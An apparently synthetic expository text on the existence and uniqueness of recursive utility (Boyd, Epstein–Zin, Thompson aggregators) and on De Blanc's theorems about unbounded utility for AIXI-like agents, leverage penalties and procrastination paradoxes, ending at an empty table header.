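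Boyd (1990), in *Recursive Utility and the Ramsey Problem*, solved this by measuring errors relative to the size of the stream. Let the size of a stream be the smallest s such that consumption never exceeds a path that starts at s and grows by 3% a year. Each stream has weight 1 + s, and the gap between two utility functions is the largest value of their difference divided by this weight. A stream that starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year has size 100, and its continuation has size 103. Moving one year ahead never raises the weight by more than 3%, so each substitution multiplies the relative gap by at most 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.9785, which makes substitution a contraction again.

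In general, Boyd's method works if d times the largest possible growth of the weight is below 1. The derivation of M/(1 − d) still applies, and in the example it shows that no stream is worth more than 46.5 times its weight. This limit grows with the size of the stream, and a stream can be as large as we like, so there is no single limit for all streams.

The weight grows more slowly if period utility flattens out as consumption rises. For the square root of consumption, we can use 1 + √s. Growth of 6% is then no longer a problem, because 0.95 × √1.06 is about 0.978, which is below 1. For the logarithm of 1 + c, any constant growth rate is acceptable. Bleichrodt and colleagues' tail robustness condition led to the same kind of inequality for discounted sums, but Boyd's theorem also covers aggregators that aren't sums.

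Boyd also points out that d need not be below 1. Let W(c, v) = −1/c + v, so that later years are not discounted, and let consumption grow by 3% a year. The yearly terms −1/c then shrink by about 3% a year and sum to about −34.3 divided by initial consumption. Even if each year counted 2% more than the one before, the total would still be finite, at −103 divided by initial consumption. So a constant below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stream's utility to be finite. Growth can help or prevent convergence, depending on whether period utility has an upper bound.

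Logarithmic utility poses a further difficulty because it falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Boyd first finds U for streams that stay between two growth paths, both above zero. For any other stream, Boyd replaces everything after period n with the tail of one of these streams and then lets n increase. The resulting utility function can take the value minus infinity and is only upper semicontinuous, meaning that utility can jump up, but not down, at the limit of a sequence of streams.

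Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero (2007), in *Recursive utility with unbounded aggregators*, use a growing sequence of sets instead of a weight. For bounded consumption, these can be the streams that never exceed 1, the streams that never exceed 2, and so on. Removing the first period of a stream leaves it in the same set, so the original contraction argument works on each set, with its own M and d. With W = c + 0.95v, utility is at most 2,000 for streams that never exceed 100 and at most 4,000 for streams that never exceed 200. Together, the solutions on these sets form one utility function that is finite everywhere but unbounded. Hosoya, as well as Bastianello and Faro, used similar sets to weaken their continuity conditions.

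This solution is unique among all continuous utility functions for streams of bounded consumption, an advantage over Boyd's method, which gives uniqueness only among functions that stay within some multiple of a chosen weight. When consumption can grow, removing the first period may move a stream into the next set, so Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero need a condition that combines the growth of consumption, the growth of W(c, 0) and the discount factor. They consider joint restrictions of this kind unavoidable. Boyd notes that Streufert found some exceptions to the simple inequality between growth and discounting, apparently only when W flattens as v increases.

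### One aggregator, two solutions

Without the Lipschitz condition, even a constant stream can have two utilities. Let W(c, v) = 2cv/(c + v), the harmonic mean of present consumption and future utility, and let consumption always be 1. The utility v of this stream must satisfy v = 2v/(1 + v), which holds for both v = 0 and v = 1.

Starting from 0, repeated substitution stays at 0. Starting from 0.01, it gives 0.0198, then about 0.039, and reaches 0.91 after ten substitutions and 0.9999 after twenty. The slope of W near v = 0 is 2, so each substitution there roughly doubles a small difference instead of shrinking it.

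We can remove the problem by changing the scale. Let z = −1/v. This is an increasing function of v, so it ranks streams in the same order. The equation becomes

z = ½(−1/c) + ½z′,

where z′ is the value of z for the rest of the stream. This is an ordinary discounted sum with period utility −1/(2c) and a discount factor of 1/2. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. With consumption always equal to 1, the only finite solution is z = −1, which corresponds to v = 1. The other solution, v = 0, has moved to minus infinity.

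So the Lipschitz condition, like boundedness, depends on the scale we use for utility and is not a property of the agent's preferences over sure streams. A theorem that derives a bound from the condition is therefore a result about a particular scale, and we still need a reason why that scale matters. Boyd ends by asking whether there is a criterion for the existence of U that works for all equivalent aggregators.

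Streufert proposed a test in 1990 that does not depend on the scale. Becker and Boyd describe it for streams that lie between the empty stream and some best stream. In each of these streams, everything after period T is replaced, first with nothing and then with the corresponding part of the best stream. If both resulting utilities approach that of the original stream as T increases, then U is the only solution with values between the utilities of the empty stream and the best one. If not, then under a mild further condition there is another such solution.

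The harmonic example fails this test because consumption of 1 for T periods followed by nothing is worth 0 for every T, but consumption of 1 forever is worth 1. The test's drawback is that it concerns U, the function we are trying to find.

Several rules that treat all periods alike have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. For the undiscounted sum, W = u(c) + v. On streams with finitely many good periods, this determines U up to an added constant, which doesn't change how streams are ranked. For the long-run average, W = v, so any function that gives a stream and its continuation the same score is a solution. For a rule that scores a stream by its worst period, W is the smaller of c and v. If consumption is never negative, starting from U = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives every stream a score of 0, and capping the worst-period scores at 5 gives another solution. An agent that uses the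 average or the worst period therefore needs more than W to define U.

### Epstein–Zin utility

The harmonic aggregator is a special case of one that economists use widely in macroeconomics and finance. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed it in 1989 to separate two attitudes that discounted expected utility ties together, namely aversion to risk and reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, write it in a form equivalent to

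V = [(1 − δ)c^ρ + δR^ρ]^(1/ρ).

R is the certainty equivalent of next period's utility, the sure utility that the agent considers as good as the uncertain one. The parameter ρ describes the agent's willingness to shift consumption between periods, and a separate parameter γ, which enters only through R, describes its aversion to risk. When there is no risk and δ = 1/2 and ρ = −1, the formula is the harmonic mean.

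For any negative ρ, the slope near zero future utility is δ^(1/ρ), which is greater than 1. With δ = 0.95 and ρ = −1, it is about 1.05. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the slope grows without bound as future utility approaches zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists. With δ = ρ = 1/2 and consumption of 1, for example, raising future utility from 0 to 0.0001 raises present utility from 0.25 to about 0.255, an increase about fifty times as large.

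Without risk, a change of scale solves the problem, as it did for the harmonic mean, because V^ρ is a discounted sum with discount factor δ (for negative ρ, we use −V^ρ to preserve the order). Risk makes this harder because, on the new scale, the agent evaluates uncertain future utility by a power mean with exponent (1 − γ)/ρ. This is the expected value only if the exponent is 1, which gives discounted expected utility again.

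Suppose ρ = 1/2 and γ = 1.5, which makes the exponent −1 and the power mean a harmonic mean. An even chance of 0 and 1 then has a certainty equivalent of 0. Adding 0.1 to both outcomes raises the certainty equivalent to about 0.183. With δ = 0.95, the agent's present utility rises by about 0.174, although future utility is only 0.1 higher in either case. Substitution can therefore widen gaps even on the scale where the periods add up. Bloise and Vailakis (2018), in *Convex dynamic programming with (bounded) recursive utility*, identify this failure of additivity as an obstacle to the contraction argument, separate from any obstacle involving time. Borovička and Stachurski report that empirical studies typically find a negative exponent, as in this example.

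### Concavity instead of a Lipschitz condition

In 2010 Massimo Marinacci and Luigi Montrucchio replaced the Lipschitz condition with a condition on the shape of W. They called the aggregators that satisfy it Thompson aggregators. In the version that Bloise and Vailakis use, W is continuous, concave and increasing, and takes no negative values. It must also have two other properties:

- W(c, 0) is positive whenever c is positive.
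- For every c, some v is large enough that W(c, v) is less than v.

Suppose consumption is constant and positive. If we plot W(c, v) against v, the curve starts above the line W(c, v) = v and ends below it. Since the curve is concave, it crosses the line exactly once, however steep it is near zero, so the stream has exactly one utility.

The argument for other streams compares ratios of utilities rather than differences, which the contraction argument uses. Suppose consumption is bounded and stays above some positive level, and two bounded solutions, A and B, assign different utilities to the stream and its continuations.

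1. All these utilities lie between two positive numbers. We can therefore find the largest fraction λ such that A is at least λ times B in every period. If λ is below 1, say 0.8, continue as follows.
2. In each period, A's utility is W(c, A's next utility), which is at least W(c, 0.8 × B's next utility).
3. Since W is concave, this is at least 0.8 × W(c, B's next utility) + 0.2 × W(c, 0). The first term is 0.8 times B's present utility, and W(c, 0) is always above some positive number.
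4. So A is always more than 0.8 times B by some fixed margin, and 0.8 was not the largest possible fraction.

Hence A is at least as large as B. The same argument with the names swapped shows that B is at least as large as A, so they are equal.

These conditions also bound utility if consumption has a ceiling. For example, let W(c, v) = √(c + 0.95v), with consumption between 0 and 1. W(1, v) equals v when v is about 1.58. If the future is worth at most 1.58, then so is the present, so repeated substitution starting from 0 never exceeds 1.58. Without a ceiling on consumption, utility has no bound. Constant consumption of 100 is worth about 10.5, and constant consumption of 10,000 is worth about 100.5. As with the Lipschitz condition, the bound depends on a limit to what a single period can contribute.

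Growing consumption again requires a joint condition. *Thompson Aggregators, Scott Continuous Koopmans Operators, and Least Fixed Point Theory* (Becker and Rincón-Zapatero, 2020) sets out the one that Marinacci and Montrucchio used. If doubling both c and v doubles W, the slope of W at very large v, multiplied by the maximum growth factor of consumption, must be below 1. In the Epstein–Zin case with δ = 0.95 and ρ = 1/2, the slope falls from infinity at v = 0 to 0.9025 at very large v, so the condition allows consumption to grow by up to about 10.8% a year. This condition limits the slope only at large v, whereas the Lipschitz condition limits it everywhere.

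When growth is uncertain, Marinacci and Montrucchio's theorem requires a limit that consumption growth is certain not to exceed in the long run. Standard models of financial markets have no such limit, because they add normally distributed shocks to growth, and these have no upper bound. Cutting off extreme shocks would create a limit and hardly change the models. But Borovička and Stachurski argue that the theorem would still be too restrictive, because it would require utility to be finite even if the best possible shock occurred every year.

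Borovička and Stachurski replace the worst case with a long-run average over all possible consumption paths. The persistent influences on growth must stay within a bounded range, but the shocks in each period need not. An Epstein–Zin agent then has exactly one finite, positive utility if a certain measure of discounted, risk-adjusted long-run growth is below 1, and none otherwise. If consumption grows by a constant factor g without risk, this condition becomes δg^ρ < 1, which is again Boyd's inequality. Borovička and Stachurski solve for the ratio of utility to current consumption, which is bounded. Utility is this ratio multiplied by consumption, so it is unbounded if consumption is unbounded.

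### Choosing between solutions

The ratio argument fails for streams whose consumption falls to zero. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero (2024) prove uniqueness by another method in *Recursive Utility for Thompson Aggregators*, with the same limitation. Bloise and Vailakis give an example with the aggregator √(c + 0.95v). If consumption is always 0, utility can be 0 or 0.95. If consumption is always 0.01, utility can only be about 0.96. So if we assign utility 0 to the stream with no consumption, adding a permanent amount of consumption, however small, raises utility to at least 0.95.

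There can also be infinitely many solutions. Let W(c, v) = c + v when v is at most 20, and c + 10 + 0.5v beyond that. The slope in v is never greater than 1, so this aggregator only just fails the condition that d be below 1. If consumption is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, it sums to 2, but the stream's utility can be any number from 2 to 20. For example, if we raise the stream's utility from 2 to 7 and add 5 to the utility of every continuation, both sides of the equation rise by 5, so it still holds. The extra 5 doesn't come from consumption in any period, only from the utility of the next continuation, which includes the same extra 5.

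When an equation for recursive utility has more than one solution, the choice of solution can affect what an agent does. *Do Not Blame Bellman* (Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis, 2024) describes a planner who has a cake of size x, no larger than 1, and can eat some of it in each period. The discount factor is 0.9. To find the value of the cake, multiply the amount eaten now by 0.9 and add the value of what remains, then take either this sum or x, whichever is smaller. The planner chooses how much to eat now to make the result as large as possible. In one solution, every cake is worth 0.9x and the planner is indifferent about when to eat it. In another, every cake is worth x and the best plan is never to eat any of it.

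Economists usually solve such problems with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the best available choice and the value of the situation that follows. *Do Not Blame Bellman* shows that the ambiguity comes from W rather than from this method. If W gives every policy exactly one utility, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. When the equation has several solutions, they come from different utility functions consistent with W.

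If all of these functions are legitimate objectives, Bloise and colleagues recommend the greatest solution. It has the same partial continuity as Boyd's utility function for logarithms. It also gives the planner a fixed rule that depends only on the present situation, while the least solution may require plans that change over time. But in the cake example, the greatest solution is the one under which the planner never eats, so a planner who cares about eating cake has a good reason to reject it despite its mathematical advantages.

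Becker and Rincón-Zapatero prefer the least solution, which they reach by repeated substitution, starting from 0. Each substitution adds one more period's consumption without assuming anything about the value of the distant future. If utility is supposed to come from consumption, this seems a better reason for choosing a solution than continuity. But the method doesn't work for every aggregator. With the harmonic mean, it gives every stream a utility of 0. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero exclude such cases by requiring W(c, 0) to be positive when c is positive.

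The Bellman equation can have extra solutions even for an ordinary discounted sum if period utility is unbounded. In Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), *An approximation approach to dynamic programming with unbounded returns*, an agent can spend its wealth or save it. Spending z in a period gives utility √(z + 1) − 1, the discount factor is δ, and savings grow by a factor of 1/δ each period, which offsets the discounting. With δ = 0.95 and wealth of 100, the best plan has a discounted sum of about 29. But the Bellman equation also has a solution that values wealth at half its amount, here 50, and has the agent save everything for ever. The agent never spends its savings, but their discounted value never falls.

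Boyd's weights exclude this solution. The true value of wealth grows no faster than its square root, so we can use the square root as a weight, and half of wealth eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that weight. Bloise and colleagues instead cap the aggregator so that the contraction argument applies, solve the capped problem, and then raise the cap without limit. For a discounted sum with no upper bound, this leads to the least solution, which is the actual discounted sum. They see no conflict with their preference for the greatest solution elsewhere, because the extra solutions here are spurious and no sequence of capped problems leads to them. With Epstein–Zin utility, several solutions can remain even after capping, so the method does not settle which one to use.

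The savings problem also has no greatest finite solution. Valuing wealth at its full amount solves the equation too, as does valuing it at twice or a thousand times that amount. *On the Existence of Recursive Utility* (Kochov 2025, revised February 2026) shows that the most general version of the Koopmans equation has a least solution but need not have a greatest one. Kochov gives a sufficient condition for a greatest solution, the "weakly contractive" property, which generalises the contraction condition that Lucas and Stokey used. Other solutions may still exist when this property holds.

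## An agent that gives weight to every computable world

An agent with unbounded utility can avoid the contradictions from countable mixtures if it assigns large prizes such low probabilities that every action it might take has finite expected utility. Two theorems concern an agent whose beliefs are too broad to meet this condition. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc 2007) covers a single action and a single response to it. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes forever, so that its utility depends on an infinite stream.

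### The agent and its beliefs

In the 2009 version, the agent takes an action in each time cycle, and the environment returns a perception that can depend on all the actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened. A policy and an environment together determine an infinite stream of perceptions, and U assigns every such stream a real number.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An environment is computable if some program can work out each perception from the actions. We can number all the programs in a programming language, though many of them don't compute an environment because they run for ever without producing a perception. De Blanc makes two assumptions about the agent's beliefs:

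- Every computable environment has a positive probability.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Some program takes any number i and returns a positive fraction, and if program i computes an environment, that environment's probability is at least the fraction.

The best-known prior of this kind is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is n bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, uses a prior like this.

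Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes two well-known problems with the universal prior. It depends on the choice of programming language, and no program can compute it. Neither problem prevents the theorems from applying. Their assumptions hold for every choice of language, and a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability is easy to compute even though the exact probability isn't. If program i computes a hypothesis, the shortest program for that hypothesis can't be longer than program i, so the length of program i gives a lower bound, up to a constant factor.

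### Utility that a program can push ever higher

De Blanc calls U computably unbounded from above if a program can read the beginning of a stream and output a lower bound on U that holds for every stream with that beginning. These lower bounds must get arbitrarily large across different beginnings, but the program may give no output for some of them.

Suppose that every perception is 0 or 1, and that a stream's utility is the number of ones before the first zero, or 0 if no zero ever comes. A stream that begins 1110 has a utility of 3, but one that begins 111 could still have a utility of 0, because the ones might continue forever. For any number n, a beginning of n ones followed by a zero guarantees a utility of n, so this utility is computably unbounded.

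No stream in this example has infinite utility. If utility were the number of ones, the environment that always shows 1 would have infinite utility and positive probability, which alone would make expected utility infinite.

### The proof

A short calculation shows the problem under the universal prior. Writing a number n into a program takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits, including a marker for where the number ends. The environment that shows n³ ones and then a zero therefore has probability at least c/n², for some positive constant c. It adds at least n³ × c/n², or cn, to the expected utility. These terms grow with n, so their sum is infinite.

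The theorem also covers priors that fall far more steeply with program length. We can show this with environments that run a program and in which the agent's actions have no effect. Environment k runs program k one step per cycle, showing the agent a 1 for each step and a 0 once the program halts. Its utility is the number of steps program k takes, or 0 if the program never halts. Let B(n) be the longest running time of any halting program among the first n.

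1. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose this were false. Then, for some constant c, f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, we can write a program that uses its own number. Let program m compute f(m) + c, count up to the result and halt. It runs for at least f(m) + c steps, which is more than B(m). But it is one of the first m programs, so it can't run for longer than B(m) and then halt.
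2. The program for environment k is program k with some fixed instructions around it. We can therefore compute its number from k, and from that the floor under its probability. Let 1/r(n) be the lowest of the floors for environments 1 to n. The function r is computable.
3. By step 1, B(n) is greater than r(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, consider the environment that runs the slowest halting program among the first n. It has a utility of B(n) and a probability of at least 1/r(n), so it adds more than 1 to the expected utility.
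4. Each environment has a finite utility and B(n) has no upper limit, so step 3 picks out infinitely many different environments. Infinitely many terms are greater than 1, and the expected utility is infinite.

De Blanc proves the general case by adding a search that takes a number m and looks for a beginning that guarantees a utility of at least m. Because checking a beginning may never finish, the search runs the check on more and more beginnings for more and more steps, until one check finishes with a guarantee of at least m. The environment runs program k, passes the output to the search, shows the agent the beginning the search finds, and then repeats one perception forever. Here B(n) is the largest output of the first n programs instead of their longest running time.

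Experience doesn't help the agent, because the environments can start by repeating whatever it has already seen. Those observations were certain in these environments, so seeing them can't lower the environments' probability. In the example, though, the problem ends when the agent sees a zero, because its utility is then settled and no longer unbounded.

These environments ignore what the agent does, so they appear in the expected utility of every policy. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In the example, this would happen if the perception after the first zero determined whether the ones counted for or against the agent.

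Leaving out the environments that ignore the agent does not make policies comparable. Some of the remaining environments, with programs only slightly longer, run the display if the agent's next action is A and otherwise show a zero at once. The proof applies to these too, so they favour A by an infinite amount. A matching set favours B by an infinite amount, so the difference in expected utility between the two actions is undefined.

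### Continuity and discounting

The theorem is narrower than it may seem, because it adds nothing new for computable, real-valued utility functions over streams built from finitely many possible perceptions. De Blanc calls a utility function computable if programs can compute upper and lower bounds on a stream's utility from its initial segment, and these bounds converge to the true value as the segment gets longer. Streams that agree for long enough then have similar utilities, so the function is continuous in the product topology. If there are only finitely many possible perceptions, as with a digital camera, the space of streams is also compact, so the function is bounded even without the theorem.

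A utility equal to the number of ones before the first zero, or 0 if the ones never stop, is computably unbounded but not computable. After a million ones, the utility could still be 0, and no program can put an upper limit on it. The function is also discontinuous, because the streams that begin 10, 110, 1110 and so on converge to the stream of all ones and their utilities grow without limit, but the stream of all ones has a utility of 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires continuity so that AIXI has an optimal policy when it pursues utilities other than reward, and this excludes the example.

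If a perception can be any natural number, a computable utility can be unbounded, such as one equal to the next perception. The 2007 theorem covers this setting, where actions and responses are natural numbers and the agent has tried finitely many actions and cares only about the response to its next one. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

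Discounting later periods doesn't change this if each period's value equals the number the agent perceives. As with the late prizes, a large enough number makes up for any delay, and a program can compute how large it must be. An environment can also deliver everything in the next period, and in the 2007 setting there is no later period to discount. Discounting works only if each period's value is also capped, which bounds total utility.

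### An alleged counterexample

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* led to a long argument on the online forum LessWrong. The post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* describes an agent whose utility equals the environment's response. For i = 1, 2, 3, …, hypothesis i has probability 3/4ⁱ and never gives a response above 2ⁱ. The expected utility of any action is then at most 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3, even though utility is unbounded.

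The example's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the agent to consider every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and the example's author chose which hypotheses to include. A commenter constructed a missing one by taking the fourth hypothesis on the list, keeping its response to every action the agent had already tried, and changing all its other responses. The author accepted the objection.

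The example shows that an agent with fewer hypotheses can have unbounded utility, and de Blanc lists a smaller set of hypotheses among the possible solutions. The difficulty is choosing which to leave out, because an agent that starts with a probability of zero for some world can never learn that it lives there. This applies even to hypotheses that may seem harmless to exclude, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics will fail on one particular day.

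Another commenter suggested keeping every hypothesis and dividing its probability by its utility. The reply was that such probabilities have no computable floor, because working out the utility requires running the program, which might never halt. One participant thought this made the theorem easy to oversell, because the floor must return a number for every program, including those that compute no environment.

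The complaint is fair for the 2007 theorem. If the floor only had to work for programs that always produce a response, we could run program i on the action, add 1 to the response, and use 2⁻ⁱ divided by the result as the program's weight. The action's expected utility would then be finite. But the complaint is weaker against the 2009 theorem. In the example with ones and zeros, environment k always produces a perception, because it keeps showing ones if program k doesn't halt. The proof therefore uses the floor only for genuine environments.

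So the theorem has to assume more than that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. Such an agent can still have finite expected utilities if the probabilities are small enough when the utilities are large. The computable floor prevents this. It is a natural assumption for the universal prior, which depends on a program's length and not on the utility of its output.

### Penalising high stakes

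A leverage penalty removes the floor by lowering a hypothesis's probability as its stakes rise. The idea comes from discussions of Pascal's mugging, a problem named in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In it, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives. The stranger can name a vastly larger number with few extra words, so a penalty for complexity alone can't offset the higher stakes.

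The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for a further penalty. If N people exist and one of them controls what happens to all the others, a randomly chosen person has a 1/N chance of being the one in control. Someone who seems to be in that position should therefore treat the story as N times less likely.

For streams of ones and zeros, we could divide each environment's prior probability by 1 plus its utility. An environment with a million ones before the first zero, for example, becomes about a million times less likely. Each environment then adds less to the expected utility than its original probability, and the original probabilities add up to at most 1, so the expected utility is finite. Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 multiplies the expected utility by a constant, so it stays finite. Updating on later evidence can't make a finite expected utility infinite.

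The agent's new probabilities are still positive for every computable environment, but the theorem implies that no program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of them.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, describes a version in which the penalty depends on the gap between the highest and lowest expected utility a policy could achieve under the hypothesis. An environment that ignores the agent has no gap, so it keeps its full probability, and every policy's expected utility can still be infinite. But such an environment gives all policies the same utility, so the agent can leave it out and add up only the differences between policies. A steep enough penalty makes that sum finite. Kosoy is sceptical that this approach is useful.

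There are good reasons to doubt a leverage penalty. It makes an agent's beliefs depend on what the agent wants, so two agents with the same evidence will disagree about how long a run of ones is likely to last if only one of them cares about ones. Beliefs are supposed to describe the world, and it seems odd to change them because they lead to an awkward calculation.

Hanson's argument avoids this objection because it counts people instead of utility. But it doesn't cover a long stream experienced by one person, such as a threatened N years of pain. We could treat the present moment as a random draw from that person's life, but then everyone at the start of life would have strong evidence that their life will be short.

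The penalty also gives strange results when the evidence is good. Suppose the stranger tears a hole in the sky, and this makes the story a billion times more likely. If N is large enough, a probability of a billion divided by N is still practically zero, so the agent remains almost certain that the story is false. But because N lives are at stake, it expects to save about a billion lives by paying, so it hands over the five dollars. Yudkowsky found this result unsatisfactory, though he couldn't see a better prior.

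### Caring about more than perceptions

De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions. This is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares about the world directly. Whether such an agent's expected utility is finite depends on its utility function.

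A commenter on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* replied that an agent can tell what it has achieved only from its perceptions. A utility over outcomes therefore becomes a utility over perceptions once the agent works out how likely each outcome is given what it perceives. But the utility over perceptions could be bounded even if the utility over outcomes isn't. Suppose an agent wants people to have happy years and watches a counter meant to record them. If it thinks that counters with very high readings are nearly always broken, the expected number of happy years, and so its utility over readings, could stay below some limit however high the reading goes.

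But the agent can believe this about counters only if it thinks worlds with vast numbers of happy years are very rare. Suppose it instead gives every computable world a probability above a computable floor, and a program can search for descriptions of worlds with at least m happy years, for any m. The proof then works for worlds as it did for perceptions. De Blanc thought such an extension might be possible. It makes little difference whether the good periods an agent counts are real or only perceived.

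An agent could also have an unbounded utility that no program can raise without limit. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception stream, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can guarantee complexities above a fixed limit, so this utility is not computably unbounded. Suppose program i has a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. Under a given policy, the stream it produces has a complexity of at most about log₂ i plus a constant. This bound grows much more slowly than the weights shrink, so the expected utility is finite.

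The universal prior falls too slowly to guarantee that an unbounded utility has a finite expectation. Consider the environment that spells out a number n and then shows only zeros. Its probability is at least of the order of 1/(n(log n)²). If its utility is at least of the order of log n, it adds at least a constant multiple of 1/(n log n) to the expectation, and the sum of these terms is infinite. So the expectation can be infinite even for an unbounded utility to which the theorem doesn't apply.

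## Bounding an optimiser that has no last period

De Blanc's theorems leave an agent like AIXI without usable expected utilities if a program can push its utility ever higher. AIXI's standard protection is a limit on its rewards. In each period the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value of

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward in period t and γₜ is its weight. There are only finitely many possible rewards, so one of them is the largest, and the weights have a finite sum. If the largest reward is 1, the sum of the weights is the cap on utility, which is again 20 for a discount factor of 0.95.

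The weights don't have to be geometric. If period t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. At any age t, half of the remaining weight lies in the next t periods, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the discount function to change with the agent's age in this way, and show which functions lead an agent to abandon its own plans.

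Weights attached to delays can make an agent reverse its preferences as time passes, which weights attached to dates never do. Suppose a reward d periods away has weight 1/(1 + d)². The agent prefers a reward of 2 in eleven periods to a reward of 1 in ten, because 2/144 is more than 1/121. Ten periods later it prefers the 1, which is now immediate, because the 2 is still one period away and is worth only 2/4. Geometric weights avoid the reversal because each extra period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

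### Any continuous utility

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter allow any continuous utility function over histories in place of AIXI's reward sum. A history is a stream of actions and perceptions. A utility function is continuous if the first n periods of a history determine its utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as n grows. AIXI's reward sum is itself continuous.

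With finitely many possible actions and perceptions, the space of histories is compact, so continuity again bounds utility without a separate assumption. It also guarantees that some policy is best:

1. For any margin, say 0.01, there is a single n that works for all histories. Any two histories that share their first n periods differ in utility by less than 0.01.
2. Two policies that agree for the first n periods therefore have expected utilities within 0.01 of each other, whatever they do afterwards.
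3. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest level that policies can approach. There are finitely many ways to act in each period, so we can select among these policies period by period, as we did with streams in the proof from compactness. This gives a single policy that, for every n, agrees with infinitely many of them for the first n periods.
4. By step 2, this policy comes within every margin of the highest level, so it reaches that level.

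Some histories may end, because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing perceptions and no algorithm can identify them all. The probabilities of the next perception can therefore add up to less than 1. If the missing probability is the chance of death, the agent also needs a utility for every finite history, and the continuity condition must include these histories too.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing probability may instead reflect ignorance about what happens next. The agent can then use the Choquet integral, a generalised average that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. When rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation has zero reward at every step, and both approaches give AIXI's usual value.

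The approaches can disagree when every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each period, and a dangerous one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the periods are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2/3 if the end means death. Under the Choquet integral it is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives 1 each period, so the agent chooses the dangerous action. The zero point also matters when the end means death, because an agent whose rewards are all negative does best to die early, as Hutter and two colleagues found in 2016.

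### Always better to wait

Wyeth and Hutter also show that without continuity, a bounded utility function can leave an agent with no best policy. In their example, an agent can act once, in any period, and acting in period t earns 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Acting in period 2 earns 0.5 and acting in period 10 earns 0.9. Utility always lies between 0 and 1, but no policy is best because acting one period later always earns more. An agent that keeps waiting for this reason never acts, which earns 0.

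As the action moves later, the histories converge to the one in which the agent never acts, but their utilities approach 1, not the 0 that never acting earns. A bound doesn't remove this discontinuity, but it does ensure that some policy is nearly best. No policy can earn more than 1, so an agent that acts in period 100 loses at most 0.01. If acting in period t earned t, any policy could be beaten by as much as we like, so no stopping point would be nearly best.

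An agent may fail to act even when a best policy exists. Kosoy's essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* describes a button that gives a utility of 1 if the agent ever presses it. Pressing it at any time is best. Because the agent can wait one more period and still get the full utility, each decision to wait seems reasonable, but an agent that always waits gets 0. Kosoy calls this the procrastination paradox.

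Discounting does not always prevent endless delay. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, consider an agent that can either end a game with a reward of 1 or continue for a reward of 0. Its utility is 1 if its discounted total is positive, and 0 otherwise. Delay shrinks the discounted reward but never makes it zero, so ending the game after any finite delay has a utility of 1. Even a planning method that starts with the correct values can choose to wait at every step and never collect the reward. The discounted total is continuous, but utility jumps when the total rises above zero.

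Kosoy's solution is to require upper semicontinuity, which lets utility jump up at a limit but not down. This excludes the button and the waiting example. When the space of histories is compact, the condition still guarantees a best policy and an upper bound on utility, but not a lower bound. For example, if acting in period t is worth −t and never acting is worth 0, utility jumps up at the limit, as the condition allows, but has no lower bound. Kosoy separately assumes that utility is bounded so that expected utilities converge.

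Upper semicontinuity allows an endless life to have extra utility. Kosoy suggests that a life of n years could be worth 1 − exp(−n/τ), where τ controls how quickly utility levels off, and an endless life could be worth 2. The utility of a finite life approaches 1 as the life gets longer, then jumps to 2 at the limit. An agent with this utility function would give up any finite life for an even chance of endless life or immediate death, since the gamble is worth 1 and every finite life is worth less. If the endless life were worth only 0.5, utility would jump down at the limit, and an agent free to choose its lifespan would have no best choice.

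### Four devices and one choice

The table applies four ways of keeping utility bounded to the same choice. The quick option is 10 good periods immediately, then nothing. The slow option is 50 empty periods, then 100 good ones, then nothing. A good period is worth 1 and an empty one 0. The ceiling in the last row is 1 − exp(−total/20), where total is the undiscounted sum. The last column shows when an agent using each method would act in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example.

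| Device | Quick option | Slow option | Best time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
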